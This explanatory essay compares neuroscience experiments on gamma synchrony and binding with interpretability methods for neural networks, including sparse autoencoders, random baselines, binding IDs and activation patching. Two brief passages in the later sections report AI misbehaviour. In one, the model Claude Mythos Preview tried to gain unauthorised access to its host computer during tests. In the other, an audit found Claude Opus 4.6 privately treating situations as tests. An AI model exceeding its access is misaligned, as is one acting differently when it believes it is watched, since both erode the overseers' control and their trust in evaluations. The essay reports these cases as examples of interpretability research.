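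This result and Histed and Maunsell's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a spike has an effect of 1.5 units if it arrives in the favourable half of a gamma cycle and 0.5 units if it arrives in the other half. Ten spikes packed together at a random time would have an effect of 15 units on half the trials and 5 on the rest, while ten spikes spread over several cycles would have an effect of about 10 on every trial. Both average about 10 units, so an experiment that did not align its pulses with the animal's own rhythm could easily miss the effect of phase.

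Histed and Maunsell's result counts against the idea that spikes have a stronger effect simply because they arrive together. The result from Drebitz and colleagues supports a different idea, that a group of spikes has a stronger effect if it arrives at the right point in the receiver's cycle. Drebitz and colleagues did not compare synchronous spikes with scattered ones, because every pulse produced a synchronous group.

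The task required attention but did not require the monkeys to decide which features belonged to which object. The experiment is therefore among the best evidence for part of communication through coherence, but not for binding by synchrony. A more complete test would shift the timing of natural signals from V2 and measure whether V4 activity and the monkey's behaviour began to favour the other shape.

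### A texture task and a model of gamma

In *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli*, Karimian, Roberts and colleagues (2026) returned to grouping. They changed features of a picture that should make gamma synchrony easier or harder, instead of manipulating spikes. They used the theory of coupled oscillators, which Lowet's team had tested in macaques and in which similar frequencies and strong connections favour synchrony.

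Eight people viewed a screen covered in small striped rings of varying contrast. The contrasts varied less in one rectangular region than in the background, but the average contrast was the same. People reported whether the rectangle was upright or on its side. The team tested five levels of contrast variation within the rectangle and five distances between rings, for a total of 25 conditions. Each person completed 750 trials a day for nine days.

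The team also built a model of a patch of V1 with 400 oscillators. The natural frequency ν of each oscillator depended on the contrast C, in per cent, within its receptive field:

ν = 25 + 0.25C

Contrasts of 37 to 63 per cent in the rectangle correspond to frequencies of about 34 to 41 cycles a second, and background contrasts of 0 to 100 per cent correspond to 25 to 50. In practice the ranges are narrower, because each receptive field usually covers several rings. Connections between oscillators weaken exponentially with distance in the cortex, so placing the rings farther apart also makes synchrony harder. The team used recordings in macaques to set the strength of the connections and their decline with distance, and did not adjust either to fit the human results.

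People's accuracy followed the model's synchrony fairly closely. They did best when contrasts were similar and the rings were close together, and more similar contrasts could partly make up for greater distance. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's synchrony multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise accuracy from 75 per cent to about 87 per cent.

The model also predicted some effects of practice. After each simulated day, it strengthened connections between oscillators that had synchronised, giving more weight to trials on which it was likely to be correct. People improved in a similar way over eight days. On the ninth day, the rectangle appeared in the opposite quarter of the visual field, and their performance fell to about its level on the second day. This fits the model's assumption that learning changes connections in a particular part of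 the visual map.

However, Karimian and colleagues recorded no brain activity. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer objected that the experiment had not shown gamma synchrony in the participants. The reviewer also noted that the model received only the rectangle as input, so it did not separate a figure from a background. In response, the team toned down its claims and added simulations that included the background. The rectangle still formed a synchronous group in these simulations.

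A more serious objection was that a dense, uniform region might be easy to find for reasons unrelated to synchrony. The team acknowledged that the picture's features almost completely determined synchrony in the model. The behavioural data therefore cannot separate the effect of synchrony from the effects of spacing and contrast. Separating them would require measuring synchrony in the brain on each trial of the same task.

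The team also tested whether firing rates in the model could predict people's answers. Synchrony predicted them better than the difference in rate between the rectangle and the background did, but the advantage was only about 1.4 times its standard error. The model used each oscillator's frequency as a stand-in for its firing rate, and it had none of the feedback or attention that binding by rate enhancement relies on, so the comparison did not test that hypothesis, which is the main rival to binding by synchrony.

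The reviewers and editor judged the evidence in the first version "incomplete". After the revisions, another reviewer called the match with behaviour meaningful but "not a demonstration of mechanism". That seems fair, because the experiment does not show that people relied on gamma. But people's performance varied with contrast and distance, as gamma does, which weakens the argument that this variation prevents gamma from helping with grouping.

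### What each experiment supports

| Experiment | What changed | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahle and Koch; Kiper and colleagues | Timing of parts of a picture | Timing has little effect on some kinds of grouping | Whether the flicker controlled the relevant neurons |
| Usher and Donnelly; Parton and colleagues | Which dots appeared together | People can group by timing without noticing flicker | Whether synchrony groups steady objects |
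| Bauer and colleagues | Relative timing of 60-cycle flicker | Imposed gamma timing did not alter two visual interactions | Whether the brain's own gamma has an effect |
| Stopfer and colleagues | Synchrony of odour neurons, using a drug | Synchrony probably helps bees distinguish similar odours | Other effects of the drug; binding |
| Cardin and colleagues; Sohal and colleagues | Activity of inhibitory cells, using light | Inhibitory cells help produce gamma, which can alter neural responses | Any effect on perception |
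| Histed and Maunsell | Spacing of a fixed number of spikes | Synchrony gives no general advantage in detection | Timing relative to the brain's own rhythm; binding |
| Kirchberger and colleagues | Late activity in V1 | Figure-ground perception needs late activity | Whether rate or timing carries the information |
| Drebitz and colleagues | Arrival of extra spikes at random gamma phases | The effect of an input depends on gamma phase | Whether natural synchrony selects signals; binding |
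| Karimian and colleagues | Contrast and spacing in a texture | A gamma-based account of texture grouping is possible | Whether synchrony occurred, and whether people used it |

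## 2013 to 2026: claims about neural networks based on observation

Researchers can alter an artificial network far more easily than neuroscientists can alter the timing of spikes, but many of the best-known claims about these networks rested on observation. A method produced output that made sense to people, and researchers inferred that the network worked that way. Several of these claims weakened when someone tried the same method on an untrained network.

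### Saliency maps

An image classifier turns the pixels of a picture into a score for each possible label. In 2013 Karen Simonyan and colleagues described a way to display which pixels matter most to a score. If S is the score for "dog" and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the map shows

Mᵢ = | ∂S / ∂xᵢ |

which is how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. In a picture of a dog on grass, the bright parts of the map often trace the dog. This suggests that the classifier relies on the dog and not on the grass.

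In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones and redrew its saliency maps. The maps should have looked different, because a random network has learned nothing about dogs, but some still looked plausible, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. One likely reason is that such maps partly trace the edges in a picture, and a dog's outline looks meaningful whatever produced it. Maps made by some other methods did change, so the test could separate better methods from worse ones.

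Like the shuffled correlogram in neuroscience, the random network provides a baseline. It measures how much of an explanation would appear without any learning.

### Selective units and probes

Other claims concerned single neurons. In 2005 neuroscientists reported cells in the human medial temporal lobe that fired for pictures of one particular person. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, this work inspired a search for similar units in artificial networks. Researchers found many units that responded mainly to one thing, such as cats, and it was natural to assume the network used those units to recognise it.

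Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, tested whether neurons with an obvious preference matter more by deleting neurons from image classifiers and measuring the loss of accuracy. These neurons were no more important than neurons whose activity made no sense to people. Selective units do matter in other networks. In one image generator, zeroing twenty "tree" units removed more than half of the tree pixels from its pictures. A neuron's preference is therefore a reasonable clue to its role, but the role still has to be tested.

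Probes raised a similar problem. In 2021 Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can read properties of a sentence from a network even when its task does not require them. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. They found that how easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. Earlier studies had trained probes on randomised networks and recovered linguistic information with surprisingly high accuracy.

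### How a sparse autoencoder works

By 2023 individual neurons in language models looked like a poor place to search for meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of an older language model, GPT-2, but these explained more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

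The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. (The "superposition catastrophe" in the binding debate is a different idea.) Two neurons can hold three features if the directions point 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the negative values leaves the right answer. When all three features are active, they cancel and every reading is zero, so the scheme works only if few features are active at once. In this example, the first neuron would respond to all three features.

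A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover the directions. It rebuilds an activation vector x as the weighted sum x̂ = a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ, and in the standard version training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

where the weights a cannot be negative. The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total weight, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose x has length 1 and lies exactly between two perpendicular directions. Rebuilding it from those two takes weights of 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. A third direction that points straight along x can do the job with a weight of 1. The penalty therefore favours directions that match common patterns in the activations. Some newer designs instead keep a fixed number of the largest weights and set the rest to zero.

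The result is a long list of unnamed directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common way to label them. A language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. It then reads 100 more passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the description to guess which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct guesses.

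This scoring method can give a high score to a label that is much too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to passages about Hindu temples but is labelled "religion". All 50 activating passages fit the label, and perhaps one of the 50 random passages does too, so the label would score 99 per cent.

### Why the features persuaded people

In 2023 researchers trained sparse autoencoders on small language models and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024 they extended the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Anyone could read the passages that activated a feature and see what they had in common. Researchers could also change a model's output by turning up a feature. When they turned up one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

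Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) compared understanding a language model to neuroscience, where researchers must also explain behaviour in terms of the firing of many cells. Superposition seemed to explain why single neurons had been so confusing, and sparse autoencoders seemed to undo it. The same combination of a theoretical problem, a proposed solution and vivid examples had made the cat recordings persuasive.

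However, the evidence was weaker than Gray and Singer's in one respect. Their recordings might have shown no synchrony between distant columns, but a sparse autoencoder always returns sparse directions because its training rewards sparsity. Finding such directions therefore did not test whether the network uses them. Researchers needed a comparison that could have given a negative result.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

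If sparse autoencoders isolate a network's real features, they should help with practical tasks. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that differed from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

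*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes another group's comparison of the two approaches across many tasks. The researchers had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and wrote that they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a strong baseline.

The features could be real and still detect harmful intent less well than a probe, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of harmful intent and a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. But a feature that cleanly represented harmful intent should have worked well on unfamiliar prompts. The results suggest that the autoencoders either missed the concept or split it among features that did not generalise.

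### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of randomised transformers, the design behind most language models. They used a family of models in a range of sizes and randomised them in several ways. In many settings, the reconstructions and the scores for labels were similar to those from trained models. The study first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, where "randomly initialized" means that a model has had no training. Its current title is *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

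A random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations. A direction that responds to the word "Paris" can therefore exist before any training, and a language model can easily label it. The label is correct, but it describes the text more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommended routinely comparing results with random networks and measuring how abstract features are, since features for words can arise without training more easily than features for ideas.

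In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one large example only about 30 per cent of the features matched. If the features are the network's own parts, two training runs should mostly find the same ones. Each run may find a different sample from a larger set of real features, but then no single run gives a complete list of them.

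### Data with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by making artificial data. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

When every feature was equally common, three of the four designs captured about two-thirds of the variation in the data, which would normally be considered a fairly good reconstruction. One of these three found only 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of weights for each data point, found 99.9 per cent. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs captured about 71 per cent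 of the variation, but the best found only 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the features are right. The artificial features occurred independently, unlike those in real language, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real models.

To test real models, the team also trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and restricted what some of them could learn. In one version, the directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

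The partly frozen version came close to a fully trained one. It captured 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 85 per cent for the trained version, and its labels scored 88 per cent, compared with 90. The two did equally well on an editing test, in which researchers swap feature values to make the model place Paris in Japan while still describing its people as French speakers. Even completely frozen directions could match trained ones when a classifier had to recognise a topic from a single feature, because with 73,728 features to choose from, some will track almost any topic by chance.

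But the partly frozen directions were not really random, because training could still change them substantially. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with a new direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the variation captured fell to 58 per cent, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. These two measures therefore detect some learning, but are not sensitive enough to certify that a set of features is correct. Korznikov and colleagues described their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

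A sparse autoencoder may learn a feature's direction correctly but not activate it correctly. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) used artificial data to examine learned directions that closely matched true ones. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9 per cent of the matches never became active when the true feature was present, compared with as many as 77 per cent in a deliberately degraded one.

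### What sparse autoencoders are still used for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders have narrowed their claim. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that other methods may be better for acting on a concept researchers already have in mind, but argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. This fits the negative results, which mostly came from tasks with a known target, where a probe has the advantage. Errors also do less harm in this use, because a researcher can treat each feature as a suggestion and test it by other means.

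In 2025 Anthropic used learned features as the building blocks of circuits, which makes the quality of the features matter more. The company has also used features to investigate misbehaviour. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published a history of the field in 2026, describes a case from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. When the model tried to gain unauthorised access to the computer it was running on, features labelled as representing security risks and unsafe code were active. The labels described the topic correctly but gave the wrong impression of the features' role. Blocking the features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been helping it to hold back.

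*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that produces sentences instead of a list of features. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. Fluent sentences could be even more persuasive than labelled features, so it matters that the team checked its audit findings with independent methods.

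### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task.

The analysis of the salmon scan tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan contains 50,000 points and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the test by luck, about 50 will pass. The salmon study became a famous warning and contributed to a wider re-examination of statistics in brain imaging.

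Méloux and colleagues argued that interpretability methods can produce false positives, like the fMRI analysis that found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. They ran 300 film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights and averaged each review's activations. Several of the main patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

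Unlike the salmon's brain, which contained no information about the photographs, the random network did contain information about the reviews, because words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" leave different traces even after random processing. The probe detected that information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

The team's first remedy is a test against random networks. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, and counts how many copies, k, score at least as well as the original. The estimated probability of such a result from random computation is

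p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of the 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A single match raises p to about 0.095, above the usual limit of 0.05.

The team used 20 copies to apply the new test to sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none passed it. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed only in the middle layers. A third experiment tested whether a small language model represents where places are on a map. The researchers randomised the later layers and kept the trained word representations, which already contained some geography. The model's final layers still did better than the random ones, so training had added something there.

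The test can therefore confirm a finding as well as reject one. With only 20 copies it is also strict, because a finding fails if even one copy does well by chance. The sentiment result is only weak evidence that BERT learns nothing about sentiment, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

Méloux and colleagues call this comparison "a very low bar". They trace the deeper problem to questions that the data cannot settle because several explanations fit equally well. The mismatched features from repeated training are one example. Statisticians call such questions non-identifiable, and more of the same data does not help. The team proposes treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They would then report how uncertain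 the answer is. The proposal is still a framework, and the paper's experiments tested only the comparison with random networks.

### The return to individual neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata challenged the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition. The essay's working hypothesis is that most neurons make sense on their own and that researchers had misread that evidence.

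In one circuit in an image classifier, a car feature seemed to spread across several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but a second examination showed that no later neuron recovered it. Shadlen and Movshon had raised the same question about synchrony, asking whether later neurons could recover the information it was supposed to carry.

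People could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the same classifier's last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with an improved architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons easy to interpret. For a language model, Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Jobs that seemed unrelated often turned out to have a common origin. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

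That example also shows that the figure depends heavily on what is treated as one job. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such choices and with how much weak activity is counted, and offers it as a rough guide.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported firmer tests on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text, the same lenient comparison used to score feature labels. A harder test used new text written from the descriptions. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words and word fragments), which would be unlikely if the descriptions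 were merely plausible.

The team also found that few neurons matter at any moment. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations it tested raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) examined how far this holds across 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear description, nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts. This study did not test the 90 per cent estimate.

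Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, also supported using neurons as units of interpretation. They examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an open model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. Judged only by what makes it fire, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

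Some evidence still points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main patterns across many neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons did. Cammarata could reply that older designs are messier. A more general worry is that a description that works on the ordinary text researchers use may fail in unfamiliar situations. Anticipating problems in such situations was one of the field's original aims, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

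The usefulness of neurons can also be tested with the comparison that sparse autoencoders lost. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

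## 2020 to 2026: interventions on neural networks and what they leave undecided

In 2020, teams led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger applied activation patching to language models, and it then became a standard way to test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Binding is a good case study for such interventions because language models face much the same problem as the visual system.

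### Binding IDs

A language model that reads "The square is green. The circle is blue" must keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model tags each pair with a vector, which they called a binding ID. The activations for "square" and "green" both contain the first pair's tag, and those for "circle" and "blue" contain the second pair's. When asked about green, the model finds the shape with the matching tag. The idea resembles binding by synchrony, in which the tag is a moment in the gamma cycle.

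According to the proposal, the activation z at a word is a simple sum:

z = f(word) + b(k)

Here f(word) represents the word itself, and b(k) is the tag for pair k. Entities (the items a question mentions) and attributes (the possible answers) have different tag vectors but use the same numbering.

In the main experiments, the model LLaMA-30B read sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", and then had to name the city where Bob lives. If the activations at "France" contain only the country and its tag, replacing them with those of the first country in another text should make the model answer as if Alice lived in that country, without changing its answer about Bob. The model's answers matched this prediction.

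Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model simply pairs words that are close together. In this type of model, researchers can change where a word appears to be in the text without changing its stored activations. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names barely changed the answers, and swapping those of the countries changed them only slightly.

### A swap by hand

The most direct test swaps the tags and leaves the words alone. Suppose each activation has three numbers, of which the first two identify the word and the third is the tag. The first pair has a tag of 1 and the second has a tag of −1:

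square = (1, 0, 1)

circle = (0, 1, −1)

Researchers can't observe a tag separately from its word, but they can estimate the difference between two tags. They average the activations of many words that came second, and subtract the average for many words that came first. The parts that represent particular words cancel out, which leaves (0, 0, −2). Adding this difference to "square" and subtracting it from "circle" gives

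square = (1, 0, 1) + (0, 0, −2) = (1, 0, −1)

circle = (0, 1, −1) − (0, 0, −2) = (0, 1, 1)

"Green" still has tag 1, which now matches "circle". When asked which shape is green, the model should answer "circle", although the text still describes a green square. If the researchers swap the colours' tags too, "green" matches "square" again, and the model should give its original answer.

Feng and Steinhardt made these swaps on the names and countries, estimating the differences from 500 samples. They corrected for the model's tendency to favour countries that came later, then scored the answers against the original text.

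| Tags swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most informative because, if the added vectors had merely disrupted the model, disrupting twice as many words should not have restored its answers.

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, but they are a weak control because most directions in a large activation space do little. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) recommends a stricter control, such as a direction fitted to shuffled labels or one matched to the natural variation in the activations.

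The tags also worked across tasks. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in the capitals task with tags from the coloured-shapes task, using texts with three pairs. The model answered 71 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 88 per cent with tags from the capitals task and about a third by guessing. The swaps worked better in larger models. The paper also reported an exception: in a multiple-choice task, another model linked each option directly to its letter without a shared tag.

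### Position, words and pointers

Later researchers mostly understood the tag as a record of order, such as "second pair". This fits the test of apparent location, because a word can keep the tag "second" after researchers move it. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested whether order is enough when a text contains as many as 20 groups of words.

They designed pairs of texts for which different mechanisms would give different answers. In the first text of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last word of the second text into the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

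| What the copied activations specify | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|
| The second group (positional) | Jam |
| Whatever goes with Ann (lexical) | Ale |
| The word "pie" itself (reflexive) | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

The model used all three mechanisms. It relied mainly on position for the first and last groups, but position accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle of the list, where the model often confused a group with its neighbours. Feng and Steinhardt's main experiments had used two pairs, so every pair was either first or last.

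These models need the reflexive mechanism because they process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" cannot include anything about tea, so to answer "Who loves tea?", the model first has to get a pointer to "Tim" from a later word. To check that they had copied a pointer and not the finished answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the usual layer, but it did when they patched the next layer, by which point the answer had been retrieved.

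They then combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula that predicted how the model would divide its probability among the possible answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored about 0.95 for one small model. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every answer as equally likely, because it makes confident predictions that are often wrong. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

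*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located separate directions for order and for word identity in the part of the model that selects which earlier words to use. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui studied texts in which each person or object has several properties, such as where someone was born and where they live now. The tags formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. When the researchers moved a city's activation across this grid, the model scored the city highest in the cell for the right person and relation, and lower farther away.

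### When bindings change

Real texts often change which things are bound together. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". The models did not seem to update a representation of the boxes after each sentence, as a person might. At the end of the text, probes could identify the contents of the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but scored below 30 per cent at locating every object mentioned.

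Probes on the activations at either the object's name or the box number could detect that the object had left its box. Erasing this signal at the box number did not change the model's answers, but erasing it at the object's name made the object reappear in them. The model was therefore using a tag that meant roughly "the jar is gone", without specifying which box it had left.

That explanation predicted a mistake the standard test could not reveal. Suppose a hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", which doesn't contain the hat. The hat should stay in Box 3, but a model that gives it a general "gone" tag would leave it out. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the object in 84 per cent of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Predicting an unfamiliar error is stronger evidence than explaining correct answers, which many mechanisms could produce. The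 explanation also predicted that a model would leave out an object that was removed and later put in a different box. CodeLlama-13B did so in 62 per cent of cases, but Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1 per cent.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied how language models handle instructions to swap the contents of two boxes. They found that the models kept the original bindings and applied the swap only when a question required it. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier words to later ones, were enough to reach 89 per cent accuracy. Random sets of the same size averaged 34 per cent. What an attention head copies depends on a comparison between a query from the current word and a key from each earlier word. The binding signal appeared in both queries and keys in Gemma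 models, but mainly in the keys in Llama models.

Even a successful swap reveals little about how the network reads the tags. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a binding task and then swapped their tags. The answers changed as expected in every test, both in a transformer and in a simpler network with no attention. Feng and Steinhardt had suggested that attention heads might compare the tags, but the simpler network must read them another way, and Li and Webb left open how it does so.

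They also trained networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB with new words. When each word always played the same role during training, the networks completed familiar patterns almost perfectly, but swapping the roles inside the network hardly ever changed the answer. When words varied in role during training, the swap worked 98 per cent of the time. Networks with nearly identical scores can therefore rely on different mechanisms.

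### A patch can open a dormant path

In the binding experiments, researchers found the tags by averaging activations. Another method is to search for the direction that changes the network's answer most when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction the network does not normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input x to its output y:

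h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third unit alone determines the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activity from an input of 5, for which h = (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now suppose the researcher patches only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The sum of those units is 1 for the original input and 5 for the other. The patch must raise it by 4, and it divides the increase equally between them:

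h = (1 + 2, 0 + 2, 1) = (3, 2, 1)

y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is the same as before, although the third unit still holds its original value. The patch took the difference between the inputs from the first unit and used it to switch on the dormant second unit. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the first two units store the number.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something away, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that one layer contributed little to this task, but the researchers found a direction in that layer which, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent. Patching the entire layer slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect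 the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent.

Such accidents can easily happen in layers like this one, which has 3,072 activations but passes on only 768 numbers. At least three-quarters of the dimensions along which its activity can vary therefore have no effect on the rest of the network. The method can also succeed, as when a similar search in the running total that carries information between layers found a direction that kept most of its effect after the same correction.

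Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They applied the same correction to the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and the unit's effect fell by 80 per cent. The test can therefore reject a correct explanation. They also noted that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's final answer only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they took to mean that it had failed to find any relevant structure. In their view, the directions are facts about how networks represent information.

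Wu and colleagues showed that the correction is unreliable as a test on its own. But they did not show that a successful patch reveals where a network normally stores a variable, which Makelov's team had questioned. The whole-layer result is hard to reconcile with that inference, because if the layer normally carried the position of the names, replacing all its activity should have changed the answer in the same direction as the successful patch did. A patch can also create a combination of activations that no real input produces, much as the electrical pulses in the V2 experiment added spikes that the monkeys' own vision had not produced.

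### Compensation and measurement

Conversely, ablation can make an important component look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models of several families and sizes. Later components often changed their behaviour and made up for part of the loss. This compensation was incomplete on average but varied widely between prompts, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution.

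Some of this repair occurs because these models rescale the final activation to a standard size before producing an answer. Suppose the activation has 4 units in favour of the right answer and 3 in an unrelated direction. Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the answer's rescaled strength is 4/5, or 0.8. If a head supplied one of the 4 units, removing it would reduce the strength to 3/5, or 0.6, with the length still at 5. But the length also falls, to about 4.24, so the strength falls only to 3/4.24, or about 0.71. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to small sets of neurons that respond when the head is missing.

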